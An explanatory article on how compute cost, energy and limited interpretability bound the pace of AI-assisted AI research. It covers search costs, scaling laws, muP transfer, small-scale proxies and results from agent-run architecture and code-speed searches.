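# How compute cost, energy use and limited interpretability bound the speed of AI self-improvement

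## How AI systems are used to improve AI systems

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to design, tune and test other AI systems, including the ones that will replace them. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, now work this way every day. At these companies, large language models write most of the code, launch experiments and read the results, while the people who used to do that work spend more of their time directing and checking it. How fast this process can go depends on the models' skill, the computing power that experiments need, the electricity that the computing uses, and how well anyone understands why a trained network works as it does.

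In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects this argument to the present debate. People disagree about whether the current use of AI to improve AI is the beginning of Good's explosion. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, describes one camp that sees the early stages of a feedback loop and another that sees a mundane change of tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

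### The improvement loop

Work on a new model repeats four steps. The first is a proposal to change the model, its data or its training method. The second is a trial, in which one candidate design or setting is trained and scored. Third, a person or an automated system judges whether the score went up, whether the gain is real and whether it will hold in a much larger model. Fourth, if the change passes, the developers adopt it in the next model. Unlike the products of most branches of engineering, an AI model helps to design its replacement, because a better model can make better proposals and run the following trials with less help.

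Anthropic tests each of its new Claude models on a small version of this loop. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), staff give Claude code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and recent versions far outdo skilled researchers. The test covers proposal, trial and judgement. It leaves out adoption because its purpose is to measure Claude, not to build its successor. People also set the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

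Toner and colleagues describe AI research as split between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. The engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. Automation has advanced further in the engineers' work than in the scientists'.

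### Architecture search and hyperparameter optimisation

Programs were helping to improve AI systems long before language models could write code. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the outputs fit the examples. Some choices must be made before training starts, and researchers have long used automated search to make them.

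Architecture search automates the search for a good neural network structure, including the types, sizes and connections of its layers. Suppose a team wants a network that recognises plants on a phone. The team considers 10, 20 or 40 layers, three possible layer widths, and versions with or without extra connections that skip a layer, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 designs. A search program trains each design on the same photographs, scores it on photographs it has not seen, and returns the most accurate one that fits in the phone's memory.

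A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training rather than learned during it, and hyperparameter optimisation is the automated search for good values. The usual example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update. A rate that is too high makes training overshoot and never settle, while one that is too low makes training slow. A program might try 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and keep whichever gives the lowest error on data held back from training. More advanced programs fit a statistical model to the trials so far to choose the next value.

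Mathematically the two are the same problem. Let *a* stand for a candidate architecture or setting, and let w*(a) stand for the weights that training produces under it. The search looks for the *a* that minimises

E(w*(a), a),

where E is the error on held-back data. The awkward part is w*(a). Nobody has a general formula for it, so finding out how good a candidate is means training it, or training some cheaper stand-in.

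In these older methods, a person lists the options and the program chooses among them, so no plant-recognising network outside the 18 can be chosen. Language-model agents loosen that restriction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing and acting. The agent reads files and error messages, runs code, checks the results and continues until it meets a stopping condition. Because it edits the training program itself, it can try anything that code can express. It might invent a type of layer, replace the rule that updates the weights, or alter the mix of training data halfway through a run.

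Chen and colleagues point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development. In both, a language model writes variants of a program, an automatic scorer runs them, and the best variants go back to the language model to build on in the next round. This is still trial and error, but with a far more inventive source of proposals. AINews' *Autoresearch* (2026) treats the newer agents as a continuation of automated machine learning, the older name for programs that tune other programs' training, and notes that language models have begun to train smaller language models on their own.

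Agents have also taken on the work that used to surround each search. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes PostTrainBench, a benchmark that tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The agent has to build the whole training pipeline from scratch with limited computing. In March 2026 agents could do this, though not as well as people. Other uses fall outside both of the classical categories. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, an employee of a frontier company had used internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks in which a model learns from a score. The employee could not have built nearly so many alone.

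### Partial automation and recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a better successor, which then does the same. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that does this fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, uses the term the same way. Its *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI, and "recursive self-improvement" for the end point at which no human intervention is needed.

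Both organisations also report that agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI appears to be in much the same position. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that humans direct.

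The best-known measure of this shift is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 it was over 80%. That figure counts lines merged into the company's codebase that could be traced to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, since the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. By the autumn, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market filing, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gave the figure as 90%. Some of that rise may come from a change in what is counted, because Anthropic's leaders had already been quoting 90% or more in the spring for a broader total that included scripts and experimental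 code.

Claude has a smaller role in directing research than in writing code. In a separate measure released in September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Even so, very little of the work happens without Claude. In August, more than 90% of it reached the level Anthropic calls "AI collaborates" or higher, according to figures from the same release reported by the Chinese news outlet 界面 (2026, *Anthropic披露AI发展指标*).

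Chen and colleagues classify systems more finely, by who validates each improvement. In the first category, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, scores each change, while people audit the outcome and control what goes into use. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the research they surveyed falls into the second category, and nearly all of it improves a system against a fixed, external standard. They reserve the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also modify the standard. Anthropic and AISI define recursive self-improvement more broadly. Their definitions would include a model that built its own successor and graded it on tests written by people, but Chen and colleagues would not call this open-ended.

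Partial automation can still cause harm. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and objected that the report's argument did not account for a large acceleration of research before full automation (METR, 2026).

The speed of AI progress matters because safeguards develop more slowly than AI does. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test protections. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it judged that recent progress had already outpaced several practices used to manage risk. Legislatures also need months or years to pass a law, however quickly a laboratory produces its next model.

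### Amdahl's law

How much faster does the whole process go when AI speeds up part of it? The standard answer comes from computer science, where the architect Gene Amdahl applied it to machines with many processors. Take a job that used to last one unit of time. A fraction *p* of it now runs *s* times faster and so lasts p/s. The remaining 1 − p lasts as long as before. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the overall speed-up S:

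S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, then p = 0.9 and s = 10. The whole job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, which makes it about 5.3 times faster. Making the same 90% a hundred times faster raises the overall speedup only to about 9.2. Even if that part took no time, the overall speedup could not exceed 10, because the other 10% would still take as long as before.

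Anthropic's figure of 90% of code can't be used as the value of *p*, because *p* is a share of time, not of lines. Suppose that writing code used to fill 30% of a research cycle, and the rest went to waiting for trials, reading results and deciding what to do. Making the coding instant would then speed up the cycle by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Anthropic's own figures show that output can grow much more than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a multiple the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR estimates, according to Salvaggio, that the company's models improved about as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. The same limit applies within Anthropic, where human review of all that code has become a bottleneck.

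The formula treats *p* as fixed, but much of the disagreement about self-improvement is over whether it is. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities. AI may keep taking over the tasks that held it back, so that *p* approaches 1 and the speed-up compounds. Automation may stop at coding and leave the choice of research programmes to people, in which case progress stays at a manageable pace. New kinds of human work may keep appearing as the old kinds are automated. Or nearly all the work may be automated, but the acceleration may still die out because each round of research yields too little to drive the next. The workshop's participants doubted that early evidence could settle the matter, since both optimists and sceptics can explain away results that go against them. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes a position between the two, arguing that self-improvement is real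 but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

If *p* does reach 1, no step would have to wait for a human, but the systems would still have to run trials. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend entirely on how much computing is available and how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

### Where the three limits act

Compute limits the trials a company can run. Each trial uses floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit developers use to measure the computing that goes into training. A company has a limited number of chips for research compute, which is the computing used for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users.

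Electricity also affects the trial indirectly, because it determines how many of those chips can run at once.

Interpretability is the ability to work out from a network's internals what it computes and why. Limited interpretability mainly makes it harder to judge changes to an AI system. Without interpretability, a developer has to infer from test scores alone whether a change is a real improvement and whether the resulting model is safe to adopt. Developers also have to guess more about what to try next when they know less about why the last change worked.

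## What it costs to search for a better design

The cost of a search is the number of trials multiplied by the cost of each one:

total cost = number of trials × cost per trial

Nearly all of a trial's cost is training. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (another name for a weight) takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while training works out how to correct it. This gives the standard estimate for a training run:

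FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A common rule of thumb is to train a model on 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. One trial at that size takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹), or about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, the trial takes 14.7 million chip-seconds, or about 4,100 chip-hours, and costs about $8,200. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would finish it in roughly four hours.

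That sounds cheap for a company that trains frontier models. But 1,000 such trials would cost $8.2 million and occupy the same cluster for almost six months. Larger models make matters much worse, because developers usually increase the data along with the parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that a single run with a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. At the prices above and 20 tokens per parameter, the costs are:

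| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 | $1.67 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $167 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 4,100 | $8,200 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $820,000 |

The number of possible trials grows even faster. If a developer tests four values of every setting, two settings give 16 combinations, five give 1,024 and ten give more than a million. Trying all the combinations of ten settings on the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $8.6 billion, and an eleventh setting would quadruple that. Architectures offer far more choices. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that letting a search program choose every operation in a network separately gave about 10⁹⁰ possible networks, so the program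 had to swap whole blocks of layers instead.

### Early architecture search and weight sharing

Modern architecture search began with an expensive experiment at Google. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks layer by layer. Their system built each network the controller described, trained it on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), and measured its accuracy on held-back photographs. It then adjusted the controller to make descriptions like the successful ones more likely.

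For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters, which are the small windows that the layer slides across an image. Each choice had four options, so there were 64 possible layers and about 10²⁷ possible networks of 15 layers, not counting extra connections between layers. The controller sampled 12,800 networks, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most training. The best one had an error rate of 3.65%, close to the 3.46% of the best human design in the comparison. Surveys differ on how long the search took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks and *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days, which would mean the search used between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days.

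Most of that computing went into training networks from scratch, after which their weights were discarded. Weight sharing avoids this waste by reusing weights across candidates. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced a version called ENAS, in which every candidate is part of one large network. The program picks a candidate, trains that part briefly, and keeps the updated weights for the next candidate that uses them. It scores a design by running only that design's part of the network and measuring the accuracy, without further training. An ENAS search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours the earlier method used.

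*DARTS* (2018) mixes the outputs of all the available operations at each position in the network, instead of picking candidates. Training adjusts the proportions of the mixture together with the weights, and when it ends, the program keeps the operations with the largest shares. A search took 1.5 or 4 GPU-days, compared with 2,000 for NASNet and 3,150 for AmoebaNet, two earlier searches. The method in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) took less than four hours on a single GPU.

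Even with these savings, people still chose the set of possible operations, and much of the quality came from that choice. In the DARTS experiments, architectures chosen at random from the set had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.29%, close to the 2.76% that DARTS reached. The scores are also approximate, because a candidate tested with shared weights may rank differently once it has its own. Weight sharing is harder to use for language models because the shared network must be at least as large as the largest candidate. It could replace 1,000 separate training runs of 7-billion-parameter models with one, but that run would be larger than an ordinary trial.

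### Fewer trials and shorter trials

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of trials. The program trains a handful of candidates and fits a statistical model that predicts how well every untried candidate would score and how uncertain each prediction is. It then trains the candidate that looks most worthwhile, either because its predicted score is good or because the prediction is so uncertain that the actual score could be excellent. It updates the statistical model with the result and repeats the cycle.

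Bayesian optimisation works best with few settings. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) cites benchmarks on which Bayesian optimisation beat random search, but notes that the standard versions do about as well as random search when there are many settings. The statistical model needs more trials to learn the shape of a larger space, and the developer is trying to run fewer trials. Each choice also depends on earlier results, which makes it harder to run many trials at once.

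Another way to save is to stop bad trials early. Successive halving starts many candidates with a little training each, drops the worst, and gives the survivors more. Despite the name, the usual version keeps a third of the candidates in each round and triples their training. With 81 candidates, where full training takes 81 units, the schedule is:

| Round | Candidates | Units of training for each | Total units |
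|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search uses 405 units, while training all 81 candidates in full would take 81 × 81 = 6,561. If 81 units correspond to one trial of the 7-billion-parameter model, the search reduces the cost from about $660,000 to $41,000. The 405-unit total includes retraining the remaining candidates from scratch in every round. If the program saves the partly trained models and continues training them, the total falls to 297 units.

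Early scores can mispredict the final result, though, so a candidate that learns slowly but would finish best may be dropped in the first round. Nobody knows beforehand how many candidates a fixed budget should cover. As *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) explains, spreading the budget over more candidates makes it more likely that the best one is dropped early, while concentrating it on fewer can waste long runs on poor ones.

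Hyperband, proposed by Li and colleagues, runs several schedules to avoid relying on just one. In their example, the most aggressive schedule is the one above, and the most cautious trains five candidates in full. Together, the five schedules test 128 candidates for about 1,700 units. On three image datasets, Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search. But on one of them, a Bayesian method with its own early-stopping rule did better than Hyperband, so choosing candidates well and stopping them early can work together. Newer systems still use early stopping. Jeong and colleagues give each candidate 30% of its planned training and train only the eight best in full.

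A search with early stopping still uses at least as much compute as training the winning design in full, and in the example above it uses as much as five full trials. Testing on a smaller model saves much more compute.

### Learning from small models

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computing used. The most common form is

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

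Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers train models at several small sizes, fit L₀, A, B, α and β to the results, and then predict a proposed large model's loss from its N and D.

The formula also predicts what extra computing will buy. If C is the computing for a run, then C ≈ 6ND, so a fixed budget allows more parameters or more tokens but not both. At the best split, the two fractions shrink in proportion to each other as the budget grows, and a little algebra gives

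L − L₀ ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

If α and β were both 0.3, for instance, the exponent would be −0.15, and using ten times as much compute would reduce the loss above L₀ by about 29%.

To compare two designs, a researcher can fit a law to each. Lourie and colleagues did this to test where normalisation layers should go in a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. These layers keep the signals inside the model at a steady size, and they can sit before or after each block. The field took nearly three years to settle on placing them before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with 1,535 runs at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. By their own compute ratios, the whole set used about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters.

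Fitted formulas can also predict the best settings. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried seven learning rates on models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. In their fitted formula, doubling the parameters lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%.

Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is designed to make such corrections automatic. In a standard network, each unit adds up signals from every unit in the layer below. Widening the network adds terms to that sum, so the same change to each weight changes the sum more, and a learning rate that suited the narrow network may be too high for the wide one. muP rescales the starting weights and learning rates of different layers according to width, so that one training step changes each layer's output by a similar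 amount at any width. A developer can then tune a small model, called the proxy, and use muP's scaling rules to apply its learning rate to the larger model.

*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) used a proxy with a width of 128 and found a best learning rate of 0.0028. For a network eight times as wide, muP divides the learning rate of the main weight matrices by eight, to 0.00035, and divides the spread of their starting values by the square root of eight, so no search on the large network is necessary. Part of the benefit seems to come from the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) changed only that rate in a standard network, making it much higher, and learning rates then transferred about as well as under muP.

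If settings carry over perfectly, a developer can tune the 7-billion-parameter model on a 100-million-parameter proxy, where a trial costs $1.67. A thousand trials would then cost about $1,700, a fifth of the price of one trial at full size.

muP needs a mathematical rule for each setting it transfers. In *AutoLLMResearch* (May 2026), Guo, Chawla and colleagues trained a language-model agent to work out such rules from examples. They gathered stored results from experiments that had used over a million GPU-hours, many of them from published datasets. The results covered network architecture, the learning rate and batch size for initial training, the settings for reinforcement learning, and the mixture of training data. When the agent proposes a configuration, a program looks up the stored score and returns it within seconds, so the agent can practise without waiting for new training runs.

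In each exercise, the agent saw the best configurations from experiments that used little compute and had to choose one for an experiment that used more. It learned first from examples of successful reasoning and then by trial and error, with a reward for making good proposals throughout. It practised on models with at most 3 billion parameters, trained on at most 10 billion tokens, but the final tests included models with up to 7 billion parameters and training runs of up to 20 billion tokens. The agent could make at most five proposals per test.

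Guo and colleagues measured regret, which is 0 if the agent finds the best known configuration and 1 if it finds nothing better than the worst. Training the agent reduced average regret from 0.247 to 0.035. In one test on a model with 536 million parameters, the untrained agent picked the highest learning rate on offer, 0.0055. The trained agent had seen the best rate fall as models grew, and it chose 0.00195, which gave a slightly better result.

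Once a developer had configured 30 different experiments, the method would use an estimated 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours than starting afresh each time. That figure is extrapolated from fewer tests. The agent chose only among configurations whose results were already stored, and the largest models were far smaller than frontier models. The work shows that an agent can learn how good settings change with scale, at least over a modest range.

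### Where small tests mislead

One of the most influential small-scale studies, published by a team at OpenAI in 2020, led companies to build large models with too little training. Its scaling laws implied that developers should increase parameters much faster than training data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, a rule named "Chinchilla" after their model. Later work traced the error to details that matter most in small models, including how to count parameters and how to tune each model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at the computing budgets of 2023 the correction cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

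Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning explains much of the bad reputation of small experiments. In their tests, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best result, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. A researcher who tries only a few settings at each size will therefore underrate the small models and draw the wrong curve through the results. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they could not see a scaling law. A rough one appeared with 64, and it became accurate only with 256.

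That result is encouraging, since small models need little enough compute to tune properly. But good tuning doesn't make predictions reliable far beyond the tested sizes. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart. Far from the data, the prediction depends mostly on L₀, the loss that no amount of scale removes, which is hard to estimate from small models. Even their result about normalisation layers depended on whether the two designs shared an L₀. With a shared value, "before" stayed ahead, but with separate values the fitted curves crossed at some size beyond the tests and "after" became the better choice.

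Small trials are better at choosing architectures and settings than at choosing data, because loss is a good guide to a model's abilities only while the training data stays the same. If a developer changes the data, a lower loss may just mean that the new text is easier to predict.

Rankings of optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight updates, can change even when the data stays the same. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a comparison of models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, in which the advantage of a popular newer family of optimisers shrank as the models grew. The ranking also depended on how long training lasted. A short test on a small model can therefore give the wrong winner, either because the model is too small or because the training is too short. In an agent-run project described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*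 (2026), a way of blending training images hurt a 5.8-million-parameter model and helped a 22-million-parameter one, although the larger model also had a harder dataset.

Transfer rules such as muP are meant to prevent these surprises, but they cover only changes for which somebody has worked out the mathematics. The original muP covers width. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) scaled depth as well as width, and the best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. With a correction for depth, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) compared two depth rules with the same optimiser, and only one kept the best learning rate roughly constant. In the image-recognition tests of *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, networks using muP did well when they were about as deep as the proxy,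 but a much deeper one learned poorly.

The learning rate also has to be adjusted for training length. The experiments in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) support a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate. A developer who used short runs to adjust the rate perfectly for width, then trained the large model for much longer at that rate, would still have set it too high.

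Zhou and colleagues tested muP in a more realistic setting, with corrections for width, depth and training length. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, on 500 billion tokens. The learning rate from their fitted formula worked better than muP's at both 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. After a final stage of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model with the fitted rate scored 43.51% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 42.23% for the muP version.

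That gap is small and comes from one family of models. The muP models still trained successfully without any search at full size, so the gap doesn't show that muP is useless. But a company that trains a model for months would want to know about even a small gap, and the proxy runs didn't reveal it. Zhou and colleagues' small runs also used a lot of compute, since their muP proxy had 2 billion parameters and trained on about 200 billion tokens.

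Some failures appear only at scale. In a large model, the numbers inside the network can grow until training becomes erratic or breaks down. Zhou and colleagues reproduced this instability by removing a normalisation step from the part of the network that determines which tokens to attend to. The signals there then grew with the width of the model. With the step in place, width was no longer a problem, but the signals changed a great deal as the amount of training data increased. A short trial would not have reached those later stages of training.

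A wrong setting may also do more harm in large models. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the range of usable learning rates for a standard network narrowed at 1.24 billion parameters, and a rate of 0.01 almost made training fail. muP did better at that size. Reusing its learning rate in models of up to 1.88 billion parameters raised the loss by at most 0.043 compared with the best rate tested, though these were short runs with one random starting point each. Similarly, in the depth experiments in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling*, a learning rate of 0.020 without a correction for depth raised the loss by 0.023 in an 8-layer network and by 0.098 in a 20-layer one, partly because the best rate for the deeper network was further from 0.020.

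This seems to contradict Lourie and colleagues, who found that larger models are easier to tune, but the studies measured different things. Lourie and colleagues varied many settings at once, in models of up to 268 million parameters, and counted how many combinations came close to the best. The other two varied only the learning rate, mostly in larger or deeper networks. A large model may have more good combinations but fail more abruptly outside them. Nobody has publicly tested this at the size of a frontier model. The sudden failures matter more to a developer about to start an expensive run.

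The most troubling possibility is that a small test rejects a good idea. Suppose that the loss above L₀ falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, where *b* is larger than *a*. The factor by which the new method reduces the computing needed for a given loss then grows as

C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b is 0.8, this factor grows by about 58% for every tenfold increase in compute. If the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one in a small trial, almost any search program would discard it. Yet it would match the old method at 32 times the trial's compute, and at a million times the trial's compute it would be almost eight times as efficient.

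Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in the biggest architectural change of the past decade. Before the Transformer, many language models used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. In experiments with models of at most 29 million parameters, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to 2017 computing budgets gives a factor of about 77. For an early version of the Transformer at 2023 budgets, the extrapolated factor is 352.

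They then estimated that training efficiency rose by a factor of 3,360 overall between 2012 and 2023. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction accounted for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. Both become more valuable as compute grows. The other changes they tested, such as newer activation functions and position encodings, each gave less than a twofold gain, and these gains did not seem to depend on scale.

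These estimates extend the curves several orders of magnitude beyond anything the team trained, so a small error in an exponent would change the multiples a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues point out that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. The general pattern is more secure than the figure of 352, because the gap was already widening within the range they measured. A small test would still have picked the Transformer, since a 7.9-fold advantage is easy to see, but it would have underestimated the advantage at larger scales. Small tests risk missing ideas that start out level with the existing method or behind it. Nobody knows how many such ideas exist, because researchers tend to drop them.

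Small tests of individual improvements can also overstate their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured each improvement separately and multiplied the results, which predicted a 21.7-fold gain. When they put all the improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9-fold, evidently because some of them fix the same weakness. Measuring how improvements combine requires more trials, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each new idea.

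Developers therefore still have to confirm promising results on large models. Suppose a team screens 1,000 ideas on the 100-million-parameter proxy for a total of $1,700, then tests the ten best on the 7-billion-parameter model. The ten large trials cost about $82,000, or 98% of the total, so even free small trials would save almost nothing. The team could save much more by testing fewer ideas on the large model, but only if it could tell which of the small results would hold. Testing the same ten ideas on the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $8.2 million.

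## What AI agents have found when they run the search

Researchers have let language-model agents run many kinds of search, from choosing the layers of a small image classifier to tackling open questions that people had worked on for months. How an agent uses its budget often shows what limited it. An agent short of compute is still improving when its budget runs out, while one short of ideas stops improving early or stops before using its whole budget. An agent can also have a good idea but carry it out badly.

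### Choosing architectures

Jeong and colleagues gave 17 tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.6, including predicting the results of chess games and classifying heart recordings. In their system, AgentNAS, Claude first proposes up to eight networks at a time, with their training settings. It receives their scores and proposes more, for up to 160 trials. It then marks up to 20 places in its best network where one block of layers could replace another, and writes up to eight versions of each block. A conventional search program then runs up to 160 more trials to look for the best combination.

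The 17 main AgentNAS runs cost $988, including $220 for the language model and the rest for GPU rental. They tested about 4,500 networks, at around 22 cents each. On 11 of the tasks, AgentNAS did better than every published method in the comparison, including expert-designed networks. Before the conventional search began, Claude's best network had already done so on 10 tasks.

Most of the gain came from changing the architecture. In one task, the network had to classify images made of four smaller photographs, and Claude's first design had an error of 69.6%. When Jeong and colleagues let Claude adjust only the training settings, 160 trials brought the error down to 57.2%. When Claude could also change the architecture, the error fell to 11.2% in the same number of trials. Architecture mattered far more than training settings on five of the six tasks they checked this way.

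Claude's designs improved quickly, then levelled off before it ran out of trials. On several tasks, switching to the conventional program at that point produced a better network than the same number of extra proposals from Claude. Jeong and colleagues explain that each of Claude's proposals is close to a fresh guess, while the conventional program systematically tests how the parts work together. But when they repeated six of the tasks ten times each, the conventional program gave a statistically significant improvement on only three.

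Compute limited the individual trials. More than a third of the successful short runs used nearly all of their one-hour allowance, so a design that learned slowly could have lost because it ran out of time. Only 1.5% of the networks ran out of memory. But a good set of options helped more than a large number of trials. On the four-photograph task, random choices among Claude's blocks reached an error of 11.3% after 160 trials, while random choices from an older, more general set of building rules still had an error of 69.1% after 1,000 trials. The tasks were all small, and Jeong and colleagues did not test language models or other generative systems.

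A much longer search addressed the common suspicion that agents only adjust settings and leave the architecture alone. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) had Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro look for a good way to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The system completed 10,469 experiments over 27 days on up to 16 H100 GPUs. The agents could choose from six pretrained networks for processing the video frames, five kinds of encoder for following changes over time, and various training options. That made 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

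Li used analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in scores is associated with each choice. Architecture accounted for 94% of the variation, and settings within an architecture for the other 6%. On a second collision dataset, architecture accounted for 75%. The winning combination joined V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video model, to an encoder called Zipformer, and Li reports that no person had proposed it. Li concludes that the agents were genuinely searching for architectures.

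However, the 94% measures which choices affected the score, not how the agents used their trials. In each round, an agent proposed three to five configurations, and an ordinary sweep program expanded these to about 25 by varying the settings. At least four-fifths of the candidates were therefore variations in settings. Much of the 94% may also come from a single choice. All of the 100 best experiments used V-JEPA 2, while 92 of the 100 worst used DINOv3, a model for still images. The agents did improve their results by changing architectures, but they made these changes by combining existing components.

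More GPUs would not have helped much. The ones Li had were training models for only 31% of the available time, because of scheduling gaps and other work around the experiments. The average experiment took about 18 minutes of training on one GPU. Most of the improvement over the whole campaign came when four bugs in the surrounding software were fixed. For the 3,003 experiments after the last fix, Li fitted a formula to the best score reached after N experiments:

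best score = a − b × N^(−0.11)

Here *a* is the score the search would eventually approach, and *b* sets the size of the initial gap. With an exponent that small, halving the remaining gap would take about 550 times as many experiments. The agents' knowledge helped most at the beginning. After 50 experiments, they had reached an average precision of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.965 for configurations drawn at random.

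### Making code run faster

Agents have had their clearest successes in speeding up code, where they can score each attempt by timing it. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 1%. The gain came from speeding up matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computation in training. A chip has to divide large matrices into tiles that fit in its fast memory, and the best tile sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote rules for choosing the sizes, timed each rule on real chips and built on the fastest. This made the multiplication 23% faster on average.

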